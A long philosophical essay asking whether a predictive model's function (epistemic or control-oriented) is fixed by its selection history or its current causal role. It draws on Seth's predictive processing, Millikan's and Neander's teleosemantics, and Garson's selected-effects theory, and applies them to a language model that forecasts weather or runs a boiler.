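# What makes a predictive model serve control: selection history or current causal role

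## Prediction, control and function

A predictive model is a structure that yields expectations about states not yet observed. Such models produce weather forecasts and, on one influential theory, much of perception. The same model can help someone find out how things are or help keep something within bounds. Some philosophers and scientists decide which of the two a model is for by how it came to exist, others by what it does now or what people use it for. These approaches give the same answer for most familiar models. They agree less often than one might expect about the brain's predictions, and for large language models they can give entirely different answers.

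Suppose a firm sells a small box that uses readings of air pressure, humidity and temperature to predict the outdoor temperature for each hour of the next day. In one house, the box sends its forecasts to a display in the hall, which the residents glance at before choosing a coat. In another house, an identical box sends its forecasts to the boiler, which fires up ahead of a cold night to keep the bedrooms at 20 °C. One evening, both boxes forecast −4 °C at dawn. What is the function of that forecast?

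Suppose two houses have the same temperature-forecasting box, connected to a display in one and to the boiler in the other. The forecast seems to be for informing people in the first house and for keeping them warm in the second. What counts as the forecast going wrong depends on what it is for. If a fault makes the box always forecast a degree too cold, that is a mistake on the display. For the boiler, it may be harmless or even welcome if the household minds a chilly bedroom more than a slightly larger gas bill.

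But other facts about the boxes could count against the obvious reply. Perhaps the firm designed the box only for displays, and the second household decided to wire it to the boiler. Or perhaps the firm tried several versions of the software and kept this one because customers with boilers stayed warmer and renewed their subscriptions. In the second case, one could argue that even the box hanging in the hall is heating equipment.

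### Regulation and function

Regulation, or control, means acting to keep a variable near a target value, called the set point, despite disturbances. *Homeostatic medicine*, a paper on how the body keeps itself stable, lists four parts of a feedback system: the variable, a sensor that monitors it, a comparator that checks the reading against the set point, and effectors that act on the variable. In the second house, these are the room temperature, a thermometer, the boiler's controller and the burner. An ordinary thermostat has all four parts but no forecast, so it responds only after the room has cooled. The forecast lets the boiler act before the cold gets in. Regulation therefore does not require prediction, though prediction often improves it.

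Set points are harder to define in living bodies. *Self-Organization of Blood Pressure Regulation* points out that the reference value for blood pressure must change with the surroundings, and *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points* disputes that blood calcium and glucose have set points. It is safer to treat a set point as whatever value the system works to restore, and to leave open whether the body stores that value anywhere.

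A function is what an item is for, as opposed to the other things it happens to do. The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Physicians find the noise useful, but a heart that pumped well in silence would have nothing wrong with it. A heart in ventricular fibrillation quivers and moves hardly any blood, and something is badly wrong with it because pumping is still what it is for. An account of functions therefore can't just list everything an item currently does. It must pick out only some of the item's effects and allow the item to have a function it is failing to perform.

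The same goes for predictions. If the residents of the first house see a forecast of minus four on the display and shut a window, the forecast has helped keep their house warm, but it does not follow that this is its function. A box with a waterlogged sensor is still a forecaster, though a broken one, even if its forecasts are useless to everyone.

### Epistemic and control-oriented prediction

The neuroscientist Anil Seth distinguished the two uses of prediction in his work on how the brain perceives the body. He starts from predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and compares its predictions with the signals that arrive. The brain can reduce the mismatch, called prediction error, either by changing the prediction to fit the signal or by acting to make the signal fit the prediction. Theorists call the second method active inference.

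In *The Cybernetic Bayesian Brain* (2015), Seth traced this picture to cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of feedback and goal-directed machines, and especially to the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. Ashby held that an organism must keep certain "essential variables", such as blood pressure and blood sugar, within limits to survive. He and Roger Conant later argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Seth concluded from this that the brain uses predictive models for control rather than to build general-purpose pictures of the world.

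He added, however, that a regulator may model its surroundings only implicitly, as the Watt governor does on a steam engine. When the engine speeds up, the governor's spinning metal balls rise and close the throttle without any forecast. Explicit inference about causes is useful when many different causes could produce the same sensory signal. Control-oriented prediction is in this respect a special case of control, and a regulator such as a thermostat need not predict anything.

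The terms come from a companion piece, Seth's *Inference to the Best Prediction* (2015), which distinguishes "epistemic" active inference, aimed at revealing the causes of sensory signals, from "instrumental" active inference, aimed at control. Seth also calls the latter "control-oriented", which is the plainer term. An epistemic prediction, then, has the job of getting right how things are or will be, and a control-oriented prediction has the job of helping to keep a variable near its target. Seth wrote that the best predictions for control are those that keep the body stable under a wide range of disturbances.

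Blood pressure makes the contrast concrete. When a person stands up, blood shifts within the body and the pressure begins to drift. Receptors in the walls of the large arteries register the change, and the nervous system adjusts the heart and vessels, beat after beat, until the pressure is back where it should be. Seth and Friston (2016), in *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*, proposed that predictions descending from higher brain areas supply the set point for this reflex. (Karl Friston, of University College London, is the main architect of active inference; "interoceptive" refers to the sensing of the body from within.)

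Suppose the descending prediction corresponds to a blood pressure of 90 millimetres of mercury, but the receptors signal 75. If the brain aimed only for accuracy, it would lower its estimate to 75, which would do nothing to stop the person from fainting. In control-oriented inference, the prediction stays at 90, and the error drives reflexes that tighten the vessels and quicken the heart until the signals match the prediction.

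The boiler uses its forecast somewhat differently. Its controller uses the forecast of minus four to anticipate a disturbance, and the target of 20 °C is a separate number chosen by the household. In Seth and Friston's account, the prediction is itself the target. Both kinds of prediction count as control-oriented on the definition above, since both help to hold a variable steady. But the boiler's forecast should be roughly true when the box issues it, whereas the blood-pressure prediction can be false while it is helping to regulate blood pressure.

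Exploring the world also differs from exploring the body. Someone who is unsure what a coffee cup looks like from behind can turn it round, and Seth and Friston give rapid eye movements as a likely case of such epistemic action. The equivalent inside the body could be dangerous, as it would be to raise blood pressure to a harmful level to see whether it comes down again. In a popular essay, *We Are Beast Machines* (Nautilus, 2021), Seth described control in outward perception as well. An expert cricket fielder keeps moving so that the angle of gaze to the ball rises at a steadily decreasing rate, which guarantees an interception without any need to calculate where the ball will land.

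The distinction between epistemic and instrumental inference is not very sharp, and Seth has never claimed that it is. His 2015 reply ends by placing the two on a continuum, with the balance depending on how much confidence, or "precision", the brain assigns to different signals. He listed how precision sets that balance inside the body among the open questions. Seth and Friston likewise describe accuracy and control as "tightly interwoven", because a regulator needs a sufficiently detailed model to regulate well. It is therefore hard to tell epistemic models from control models by checking their accuracy, since we would expect high accuracy from a good epistemic model and from many good control models.

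Seth's favourite illustration of the opposite view is a four-legged robot that works out its own shape in order to walk, but this example does not remove the difficulty. He wrote in the reply that it does not matter whether the robot's self-model is accurate, so long as it works. Yet in the companion paper, the robot ranks its candidate self-models by how well they predict the signals from its own joints and limbs, which is a narrower kind of accuracy.

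It is well established that reflexes regulate blood pressure, but the idea that the signals descending to those reflexes are predictions is a hypothesis. Seth and Friston acknowledged in 2016 that direct evidence for or against it was still lacking. They relied on the anatomy of the relevant brain areas and on the likelihood that perception of the body works like perception of the world.

Seth and Tsakiris (2018) still built on the hypothesis in *Being a beast machine*. They called predictive regulation of the body "instrumental interoceptive inference" and proposed it as the basis of the experience of being an embodied self. Musculus, Tünte and colleagues (2021), in *An Embodied Cognition Perspective on the Role of Interoception*, summarise the overall goal of this inference as allostasis, which means maintaining bodily variables by adapting to change. Regulation may not be enough for felt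 selfhood, however, and *From Insentient Allostasis to Adaptive Bodily Selfhood* (2026) objects that anticipatory regulation continues in dreamless sleep.

### Three grounds in one passage

The most recent of these statements, in Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), is the most informative about what "for" might mean. Seth sets out the distinction again in two consecutive paragraphs. His example is again blood pressure, which rises briefly as we stand up and so prevents fainting. He supports his claims about what predictions are for in three different ways.

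Seth begins with the "functional role" of interoceptive inference, which he thinks is likely to have more to do with regulating the body than with discovering what is there. A role in this sense depends on how the system is organised now. Earlier in the article, Seth explains that mental states play roles through their interactions with sensory inputs, motor outputs and other mental states. One would check such a claim by tracing where the predictions go and seeing what changes when they stop.

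A few sentences later he suggests that the "evolutionary driver" for predictive processing may have been the need to stay alive through allostasis. Because this is a claim about evolutionary history, recordings from a living brain might make it more or less plausible but could not establish it. What a mechanism does now may differ from what it was selected for.

Seth also gives predictions a "broad function", which is figuring out what is there for the predictions behind visual experience and allostatic regulation for those behind emotion. He argues that these functions fit how the experiences feel, since we see objects laid out in space, whereas emotions feel good or bad. That fit is some evidence, but it does not explain what makes regulation the function of a prediction.

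Blood pressure poses no problem here, since regulation is plausibly both what the predictions do and why animals have them. Vision is harder, because Seth's evolutionary suggestion is about predictive processing as a general mechanism behind conscious perception, which includes seeing. If a prediction's origins determine what it is for, visual predictions are for staying alive, and it is no longer obvious why he should class them as epistemic. The conflict is clearer in the 2021 essay, where he writes that, in evolutionary terms, brains are not for perceiving the world.

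Seth could fairly answer that natural selection may later have favoured animals that saw accurately, so that finding out what is there is the particular way vision helps an animal survive. But that answer depends on choosing which period of history counts and which of several effects to credit. His 2025 argument was about consciousness and did not require him to choose. Philosophers who do choose use the term "selected functions" when they appeal to past selection, and "causal-role functions" when they appeal to a part's present contribution to a larger system.

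### The case of language models

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token of a text, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, the first stage, developers run the model over an enormous body of existing text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the tokens that came next. Post-training adjusts the weights further, using demonstrations of good answers, people's ratings, or rewards for results such as code that passes its tests. In deployment, when people use the model, the weights normally stay fixed. Software picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The finished text may go to a reader or to other programs that act on it.

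A language model could take the place of the weather box. One person asks it how cold the night will be and reads the reply. Another has connected it to a building's sensors and lets it set the boiler. If function depends on the training objective, the model's predictions are for whatever training favoured. After pre-training alone, that seems to be getting the next token right, which sounds epistemic, though post-training on rewards complicates this answer. If function depends on deployment use, the predictions serve control in the building and inform the person who asked, and this could change if the two swapped arrangements. If function depends on the model's internal dynamics, predictions serve control when they feed a part of the network that holds a quantity near a target and counteracts whatever pushes it away, even if neither the developers nor the users intended this.

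Before any test can start, someone has to specify the model, who or what acts on its predictions, and which effect those predictions are supposed to bring about. It makes sense to test the training objective first, because developers write it down and can often say which data and rewards shaped the weights. Internal dynamics come next. To look for regulation inside a network, researchers have to change one part deliberately and see what depends on it, and they can use the training record to choose which part to change. Deployment use is the easiest of the three to observe, but it varies between customers, so it is best weighed after the results on the other two.

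## Specifying the model, its consumer and the effect in question

In the building where a language model sets the boiler, software sends the model the sensor readings and the weather report every quarter of an hour. The model outputs a short text, and a script extracts the boiler setting and applies it. The question of whether the model's predictions are for accuracy or for control has no answer yet, because at least five things in this arrangement could have a function, and each has its own consumer, meaning whatever acts on it.

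| Item | What it is | What acts on it | An effect it might be for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training adjusted | The software that runs the network | Good predictions across many kinds of text |
| Internal feature | A pattern of activity that goes with some property of the text, such as a falling temperature | Later parts of the network | Making the boiler setting depend on the trend |
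| Probability distribution | A probability for every possible next token | The software that picks a token | Giving suitable continuations the best chance |
| Sampled token | The token that the software picks | The network at its next step, then a script or a reader | A text that someone or something can act on |
| Whole product | All of these, plus instructions, sensors and script | The building's owner | Bedrooms at 20 °C, or a smaller gas bill |

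The word "prediction" is ambiguous here. The network predicts text at each step, and the finished text may also contain a prediction about the night, such as a low of −4 °C. If January weather reports often mention minus four, the network may rightly give those words a high probability, but that probability would be a poor reason to light the boiler.

Some of the items are also very short-lived. A probability distribution lasts a fraction of a second, and that exact distribution may never have occurred before, in which case it has no predecessors whose effects could explain why it exists. Ruth Garrett Millikan's *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) addresses this difficulty using the example of a chameleon. A mechanism in the chameleon's skin rearranges pigment to match the background, which hides the animal from predators. If a chameleon sits somewhere no chameleon has sat before, its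 colouring may be new, but it still has the function of hiding the animal. Millikan generalises that a stage in a functional process has the function of helping to produce the later stages, even if that stage is unique. A new probability distribution can likewise have a function if the weights and software producing it have one.

Millikan writes about selected functions, and what counts as selection is a separate question. But someone who prefers causal-role functions still has to specify the item, its consumer and the relevant effect.

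### The sender-receiver model

Millikan's theory belongs to teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain a signal's meaning by the functions of the mechanisms that make and use it. *Teleosemantics and the free energy principle* (Mann and Pain, 2022) sets out its basic model, and Artiga's *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* illustrates it with beavers. A beaver that notices danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers hear the splash and take cover.

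The sender is the mechanism in the first beaver that produces the splash, and the splash is the signal. The consumer, or receiver, is the mechanism in each listening beaver that makes it flee at the sound. Sender and consumer share the function of getting beavers out of danger. The external state is the danger, since fleeing does no good unless there is danger.

The listening beaver needs to flee when danger is near, but it may not be able to see the danger. The sender splashes when danger is near, and the listener does better by fleeing when it hears a splash than by fleeing at random or staying put. We can't explain this success without mentioning that splashes have accompanied danger often enough. According to teleosemantics, that relation makes the splash mean that danger is near. If a beaver slaps the water because of a falling branch, the splash is false and the listeners waste energy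 fleeing.

Artiga states the conditions more exactly. A producer *P* has the function of helping a consumer *C* by producing a signal *R* when a state *S* obtains. *C* has the function of producing an effect *E*, and the least detailed explanation of how *C* has performed this function in the past mentions *S*. The phrase "least detailed" excludes gravity and the beaver's blood supply, which were also necessary for beavers to escape. The signal does not have to succeed most of the time. Millikan points out that the eyeblink reflex may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye.

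Mann and Pain assume that sender and consumer cooperate fully, and they admit that this is an idealisation even within one organism. It is a much bigger idealisation for commercial products such as language models, because the firm that trained the model, the customer who pays for it and the person who reads its output may all want different things.

### Descriptive and directive content

In an example Millikan borrows from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a shopping list and an inventory can contain the same words. If the list does not match what is in the bag, a shopper should change what is in the bag, while someone taking inventory should correct the list.

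Millikan calls the shopping list directive and the inventory descriptive. A signal is directive if its function is to guide its consumer to bring about the condition it represents, as a blueprint guides a builder. A signal is descriptive if the condition it represents must hold for the consumer's response to succeed in the normal way. For example, the belief that there is an umbrella in the hall cupboard helps someone stay dry only if there is one there.

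A descriptive signal can also be control-oriented. Millikan says explicitly that a signal's function is not what makes it descriptive. A descriptive signal must be true for its consumer to succeed, but the consumer's task can be anything. When the weather box sends the boiler a forecast of −4 °C, the forecast is descriptive, because an early start makes sense only if the night will be cold. If the forecast gets its function from the boiler, it is also control-oriented. In Seth and Friston's account of blood pressure, by contrast, the prediction is directive, because the reflexes act to make it true. Showing that a prediction describes something is therefore not enough to show that it is epistemic.

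Some signals are both descriptive and directive. Millikan calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. When a hen finds food, she makes a special call and her chicks come to eat. The call is descriptive because the chicks benefit only if there is food, and directive because its function is to bring them to the food. Millikan assumes that the chicks come without first forming a belief about the food and working out what to do. She thinks such signals are more primitive than pure descriptions and pure commands, because an animal must combine a pure description with a goal, or a pure command with facts, to act on it.

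The hen's call has two different contents, "there is food here" and "come here and eat". In a human intention, the two contents may be the same. Someone's intention to go to the shop gets them to the shop and also lets them plan the rest of the afternoon around the trip.

A signal can also have different contents for different consumers. The motor command to raise an arm is directive for the arm muscles but descriptive for other parts of the motor system. Those parts use it as a sign that the arm is about to go up, and tense the legs and trunk in advance to keep the body balanced.

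Artiga objects that Millikan's theory makes every representation a pushmi-pullyu. In the theory, every representation has a consumer with some effect to produce, so every representation has the function of leading a consumer to produce an effect. Artiga argues that this function is enough to make a representation directive. If he is right, we cannot tell whether a prediction is for control by checking whether it has directive content.

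Artiga considers and rejects the reply that only signals tied closely to particular responses are directive, which would make a belief that could lead to thousands of different actions purely descriptive. He argues that a signal has a definite descriptive content only if it is supposed to help produce a definite set of effects. Millikan's defenders could answer that "any of these thousand actions" is not the kind of effect that explains why a signal persists. This seems reasonable, but it means that anyone who says a prediction is for control must name a particular effect, not just show that the consumer does something with the prediction.

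Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, takes almost the opposite view of close ties between signals and responses. A motor neuron in the spinal cord makes a muscle contract when it fires, but Ward considers this a trigger, not a command. In her view, a state is a directive representation only if it can bring about an outcome through different behaviours. For example, a state in a monkey's premotor cortex may lead the monkey to grasp objects of different shapes with different combinations of fingers. The state must also contribute specifically to that outcome. Brain activity that maintains balance helps someone throw a ball but does not represent throwing.

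If a token in the heated building always switches on the same relay, Ward would presumably call it a trigger. An internal feature that warmed the bedrooms by firing the boiler on some nights and closing the shutters on others would more plausibly be directive. But a trigger can still have a function, as the heart does. So Ward's test helps decide whether a state represents a goal, but a state that fails it may still have the function of control.

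### Predictions and errors in the brain

Nicholas Shea (2013) noted in *Perception versus action* that the brain may use the same computation to reduce prediction error in perception and in action. But if the brain has a goal for blood sugar level, it can't remove the error by changing its expectation, so the animal has to act, for instance by eating.

Philosophers say that perceptual predictions and goals differ in direction of fit. Perceptual predictions, like beliefs, are supposed to fit the world, whereas the world is supposed to be made to fit goals. Shea said that supporters of predictive processing needed to explain what determines a given prediction's direction of fit.

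*Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* (Pain and Mann, 2024) applies the sender-receiver model to these predictions. In predictive processing, the brain contains a hierarchy of models. Each model sends predictions to the model below it and receives prediction errors in return. The higher model is the sender of predictions and the lower one is their consumer, with the roles reversed for prediction errors.

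A higher model, further from the senses, could inform a lower one that is closer to them. Pain and Mann compare the higher model to a housebound analyst who gets letters from many forgetful servants and can eventually know more than any one of them.

Their main example is a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. The rat's brain predicts the sensations it would have if the lever were pressed. The lever is still up, so this prediction misrepresents it. Lower models hold the prediction fixed, so the rat can remove the error only by moving, and the prediction becomes true once the rat presses the lever. The prediction therefore has descriptive content, which is false at first, and directive content, which is to press the lever. The prediction error represents how far off the prediction was, and its directive content is to revise the model or change the world.

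This account explains the content of predictions better than their function. Pain and Mann argue that the function of each model is at least to minimise prediction error over the long term. They consider this equivalent to representing the world accurately, because doing one entails doing the other. But two effects can occur together without both being functions. For example, a heart makes a thumping sound when it pumps blood, but only the pumping is its function. The rat can reduce prediction error by learning about the lever or by pressing it, which is the difference between epistemic and control-oriented prediction.

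Pain and Mann also say that learning favours an accurate model of the lever because it helps the rat get food, so accuracy here is a means to that end. Their analysis is conditional on the brain containing such hierarchies, which they do not consider settled.

### Direction of fit through selection

In his blog post *Teleosemantics!* (2023), the AI researcher Abram Demski suggests a simpler way to think about direction of fit. A good map and its territory contain equal information about each other, so information alone doesn't explain why the map is about the territory and not the reverse. Demski's answer is that someone optimised the map to fit the territory. The mapmaker could in principle also improve the fit by moving the hills, but instead selects among possible maps.

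This suggests that we can tell whether a signal is descriptive or directive by checking which changes, the signal or the world, when the two do not match. If the firm behind the weather box finds that last month's forecasts were wrong, it changes the software. It is selecting forecasts to fit the weather, so the forecasts are descriptive. If the bedroom is at 18 °C and the target is 20 °C, the boiler's controller heats the bedroom to match the target, so the target is directive.

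In an earlier post, *Partial Agency*, Demski applies the same idea to machine learning. A predictor might become more accurate by making the world easier to predict. Supervised learning, which corrects a program's answers against known ones, does not exploit this. Demski thinks this is good, since the point is to make the map match the territory. By contrast, reinforcement learning, which trains a program on rewards, can favour actions that work together over time. Whether this contrast holds for a particular language model depends on how its developers trained it.

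We also have to decide which process we are asking about. Suppose the household gets a large gas bill and lowers the target to 18 °C. The household has adjusted the target to its circumstances, but the controller still adjusts the room's temperature to match the target. Similarly, evolution may have adjusted an animal's blood-pressure targets to suit its way of life, even though the animal's reflexes regulate its blood pressure without changing those targets. The target is directive for the controller or the reflex, whatever process set it.

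### Chains of functions

The heart contracts, which pumps blood and so circulates oxygen round the body. All three are functions of the heart because each helped animals survive. A cardiologist who says that the heart is for pumping and a lung specialist who says that it is for supplying oxygen are not disagreeing.

Predictions can also have chains of functions. If the firm kept its forecasting software because accurate forecasts let boilers start at the right time, which kept customers warmer, then the forecasts have the function of being accurate as a means to control. Demski similarly points out that agents that choose all their actions for the consequences can still optimise some of their statements for accuracy, as a subgoal.

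Regulation can also serve inquiry. A telescope's motors regulate its direction, keeping it pointed at a star as the Earth turns, so that astronomers can find out about the star.

This partly dissolves the question of whether a prediction is epistemic or control-oriented. If one person says that the forecast is for getting the temperature right and another says that it is for keeping the bedroom warm, both may be correct, because they are describing different steps in the same causal chain.

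But accuracy may not be part of the chain. Suppose the firm tested an accurate version against one that always forecast a degree too cold, and kept the cold version because customers complained less. The software was then not selected for being exactly right, though being roughly right might still have mattered. Cases like this, where accuracy and control conflict, are better evidence about a prediction's function than cases where both favour the same forecast.

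We also need to decide which of a prediction's effects to ask about. For evolved mechanisms, the chain of effects eventually leads to survival and reproduction. If we classified predictions by the last effect in the chain, all the predictions that evolution gave animals would be for staying alive, even the visual ones. If we classified them by the first, most would be epistemic, because predictions usually help by being at least roughly right. We would learn little about any particular prediction from either rule.

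It seems better to look at the consumer. The forecast goes to the boiler's controller, whose function is to keep the room near 20 °C, so the forecast is control-oriented relative to that consumer. Once we specify this chain, we don't need to choose between accuracy and control in general. We can answer the narrower question of whether this particular consumer is regulating something or finding something out.

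### Mistakes from skipping this step

A part of a product does not necessarily have the function of the whole. Even if the heating product is for keeping the bedrooms at 20 °C, some predictions inside it may not be for that. For example, the network at some point predicts whether the next token will be a comma, and the comma may make no difference to the boiler.

In his post on teleosemantics, Demski distinguishes optimising each claim individually to be true from optimising a set of claims together. His concern is honest communication, but the distinction also applies to training and helps to explain the mistake. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to improve predictions across a huge body of text and does not select each prediction separately. Some predictions may therefore be useless or even harmful, although the weights do well overall.

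The opposite mistake is to assume that a whole has the same function as one of its parts. A car's engine burns petrol, but the car is not for burning petrol. Similarly, the heating product may be for keeping people warm even if its weights are for predicting text.

It is also easy to confuse the consumers of a model's text with the consumers of its internal features. If an engineer finds that the script uses the model's text to regulate the bedrooms, she has learned something about the text's function in that building. This doesn't show that any feature inside the network regulates anything, because the consumers of that feature are other parts of the network. If the owner then replaced the script with a caretaker who reads the text and decides what to do, the engineer would have to reconsider what the text is for, but the network would use its internal features as before.

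## Establishing what a model was selected for

If the firm behind the weather box kept its software because accurate forecasts let boilers start on time, that history seems to tell us what the forecasts are for. In 1973 the American philosopher Larry Wright built a general definition of function on this idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, the function of X is Z if and only if:

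- Z is a consequence of X's being there, and
- X is there because it does Z.

Animals have hearts because hearts circulate blood, not because they thump. Wright meant his formula to cover tools as well as organs.

Christopher Boorse replied to Wright's formula in 1976 with a counterexample. A scientist builds a laser and connects it by a rubber hose to a supply of chlorine gas. The hose splits, and the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The split is still there because it releases gas, so under Wright's formula releasing gas is its function. Wright later conceded a similar case, in which a man grips an electrified pole and the current prevents him from letting go. The formula implies that his grip is for letting electricity run through him.

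The formula also has trouble with broken things, because its first condition requires Z to result from X, and a stopped heart produces no circulation.

### Selection among earlier instances

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander repaired the definition by appealing to what an item's predecessors did. *In Defense of Proper Functions* gives a rough version of Millikan's (1989) account. An item has F as a proper function if it is a reproduction, such as a copy, of earlier items that performed F, and if it exists because they performed it. A second clause gives functions to the products of devices that already have them, such as the chameleon's new colouring. Neander's 1991 definition, written for physiology, is narrower. An organ's function is whatever organs of its type did that helped the animal's ancestors pass on their genes and caused natural selection to favour the genes for the organ.

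Neither definition gives the split hose a function. The split happened to prevent its own repair, but it is not a copy of earlier splits that multiplied by leaking gas. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping, because the hearts it descends from pumped.

Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, however, describes a living counterpart of the hose, a fruit-fly gene that disables sperm that lack it. In males with one copy, 95–99% of the working sperm carry the gene, while males with two copies are sterile or die young. Disabling these sperm explains why the gene survives, but biologists do not call that its function. Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore added that a functional trait must have helped the larger system that contains it.

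Buller also distinguishes two theories that their defenders often treat as one. On the strong theory, a trait has a function only if there were once alternatives to it in the same environment and its bearers did better than theirs because of what it did. The weak theory requires only that the trait is heritable and helped its earlier bearers survive or reproduce. For example, if no mutation ever produced an alternative to a process that helps make sperm, that process has a function only on the weak theory.

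An item's history provides a standard for malfunction and helps to explain why the item exists, which a list of its current effects does not. Millikan's example of malfunction is a can opener so defective that no amount of force will make it open a can. It is still for opening cans, because its history, rather than its present condition, determines what it is for. History also matters when biologists say that zebras' stripes are for deterring biting flies, since they are usually also explaining why zebras have stripes. This explanation isn't circular, because the stripes of earlier zebras deterred flies, and that helps to explain why zebras have stripes now.

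Some people think that explaining function by selection history answers the wrong question. In the online discussion *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, Ramana, Steve and John consider the complaint that evolution explains how a thing with a function came about, but not what about the thing gives it that function. Another common objection is that William Harvey discovered what the heart does without knowing about natural selection.

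Millikan replies that she is defining what functions are, not what people have in mind when they talk about them. She compares her definition to the discovery that water is H₂O, since people drank water and talked about it for millennia without knowing this. A complex, apparently purposeful structure is good evidence of a selection history, but it is not what makes something have a function, just as turning litmus paper red is good evidence of acidity but not what acidity is. This seems a fair defence, though it makes functions harder to establish, because inspecting an item gives only indirect evidence of its past.

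### Later versions

Penguins' flippers descend from wings that selection favoured for flight, but nobody thinks a penguin's flippers are defective because it can't fly. Godfrey-Smith and Paul Griffiths therefore proposed "modern history" versions of the theory, in which only recent selection counts. Selection can be recent even when a trait stopped changing long ago, because it may still be weeding out harmful mutations. If there has been no variation for a while, selection has had nothing to weed out, and Peter Schwartz suggested that a trait can then keep its function as long as it remains useful.

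Justin Garson's *A generalized selected effects theory of function* (2016) makes a more radical change by dropping the requirement of reproduction. Neurons do not have offspring, but some last longer than others because of how they are connected, and Garson thinks that what they did to outlast the others can be their function. He says the same about trial-and-error learning. If a baby finds that a piercing cry brings its father sooner than a softer one and keeps using it, then the function of the piercing cry is to bring the father.

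Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* lists these products of neural selection and conditioning among the cases that Garson thinks Millikan's theory cannot capture. Millikan's defenders answer that it can. Brandon Conley, for instance, argues that a connection between neurons gets a function from the evolved mechanism that prunes such connections.

Without reproduction, though, excluding cases like the split hose, which persists because of what it does, is harder. Garson's critics prefer the example of rocks on a beach, where soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain, but the hardness isn't for resisting erosion. Garson first answered that selection needs a population whose members affect one another's chances of persisting, which scattered rocks do not. The critics then changed the example to rocks in a heap, which grind against each other,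 and later to rocks in a tumbler, where every rock can hit every other.

Garson has since revised the definition so that a function is an activity that caused a trait's differential reproduction or retention in a population. A population is now a group of individuals of the same type that use common resources and thereby affect each other's ability to use them. Animals drinking at the same pool qualify, whether they push each other aside or cooperate to drive off another species. Rocks in a tumbler don't qualify because they share no such resource, and the split hose doesn't because there is only one. Developing neurons plausibly qualify, since many depend on limited supplies of growth factors. It is less clear what resource two ways of crying share, though perhaps they compete for occasions to cry.

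Nicholas Shea's theory in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) relaxes many of the evolutionary commitments of earlier theories, according to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026). Shea asks what has stabilised a system's tendency to produce an outcome, and he accepts three kinds of process. Natural selection may have favoured organisms that produced the outcome. The outcome may have helped this particular organism persist and so keep producing it. Or the organism may have learned from feedback to produce it. The last two can happen within one lifetime and don't require a population.

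### The working test

All these versions lead to roughly the same practical question: which of the many properties of an item's past outputs made a causal difference to whether the item was kept?

Mann and Pain treat training a rat to press a lever for food as selection within a single animal. Earlier presses are the "ancestors" of the present one, and the disposition to press has proliferated in the sense that it is now more likely to occur than its alternatives. They add that the relation between learning and natural selection is unsettled. Each press moved the lever, made a click, used some energy and delivered a pellet. An experimenter can separate these effects to find out which of them mattered. If the rat stops pressing when the lever clicks but delivers nothing, and continues when the lever is silent but delivers pellets, then the food kept the habit going.

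The same procedure works for the prediction of a lowered lever, which, on Pain and Mann's account, the rat makes true by pressing. When the pellets stop, the prediction is still just as accurate after every press. If the rat stops making the prediction anyway, accuracy alone did not sustain it, and the prediction seems to be for getting food. Whether it is also for control depends on whether food strengthened the habit because it corrected a shortage in the rat's body. One way to check is to feed the rat well beforehand and see whether it still learns from pellets.

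Predictions about the body are harder to test because most of the relevant history can't be observed. On Seth and Friston's account of blood pressure, an ancestor whose brain held its blood pressure prediction steady would have stayed standing, while one whose brain accurately lowered the prediction might have fainted. So if the mechanism exists, it was probably selected for stability rather than accuracy.

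This is an inference about what selection would have favoured, without direct evidence of what it did favour. Buller's strong theory also requires evidence that ancestral animals varied in how they predicted their blood pressure, and such evidence is likely to be scarce. Buller reports that field studies had found selection acting on many features of body shape but on strikingly few physiological traits, most likely because physiology varies less. The weak theory requires only that the mechanism is heritable and helped earlier animals to stay alive, which is much easier to believe.

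We should not expect all predictions about the body to have the same function. Suppose an animal learns to expect a fall in blood sugar at a certain hour and eats beforehand. Garson and Shea could both look for that expectation's function in the animal's own lifetime. If the animal kept the expectation because meals at that hour prevented the fall, the expectation is for control. But another part of the brain might predict the same fall to learn how long a meal keeps blood sugar up. If it kept its method because the estimates were right, that prediction is epistemic.

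### The frog and the fly

The working test does not always single out one effect. A frog snaps at flies, but also at almost anything else small, dark and moving, such as a pellet that an experimenter flicks past it. Some state of the frog's visual system triggers the snap. Jerry Fodor objected in 1990 that we cannot tell from a selection history whether that state is for detecting flies or for detecting small dark moving things. If the small dark moving things in the frog's pond were always flies, detecting either would have been equally useful. But snapping at the pellet is a mistake only if the state is for detecting flies.

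The usual reply relies on Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *for* a property and selection *of* it. A polar bear's coat is warm and heavy. Both properties spread, but only the warmth helped bears survive, so there was selection for warmth and merely selection of weight. This is the working test again, and it handles properties that spread only because they accompanied a useful one.

Neander pointed out that this does not settle the case of the frog. The frog got food by detecting small dark moving things, so both the detecting and the feeding caused the mechanism's success. She compared the case to a gene that changes an antelope's haemoglobin. The antelope's blood then takes up more oxygen, so it can climb to richer pasture and become healthier. Every step after the change in haemoglobin was good for the antelope and helped the gene to spread.

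Millikan's solution is to look at the consumer of the visual state, the frog's prey-catching system. That system helped to feed ancestral frogs only when there was food where the tongue landed, so the state means that there is food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented it. Neander looks instead at the producer of the state, the visual system. A frog's visual system cannot respond to nutritional value, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. She concludes that the state represents something small, dark and moving, and that the frog has seen the pellet correctly.

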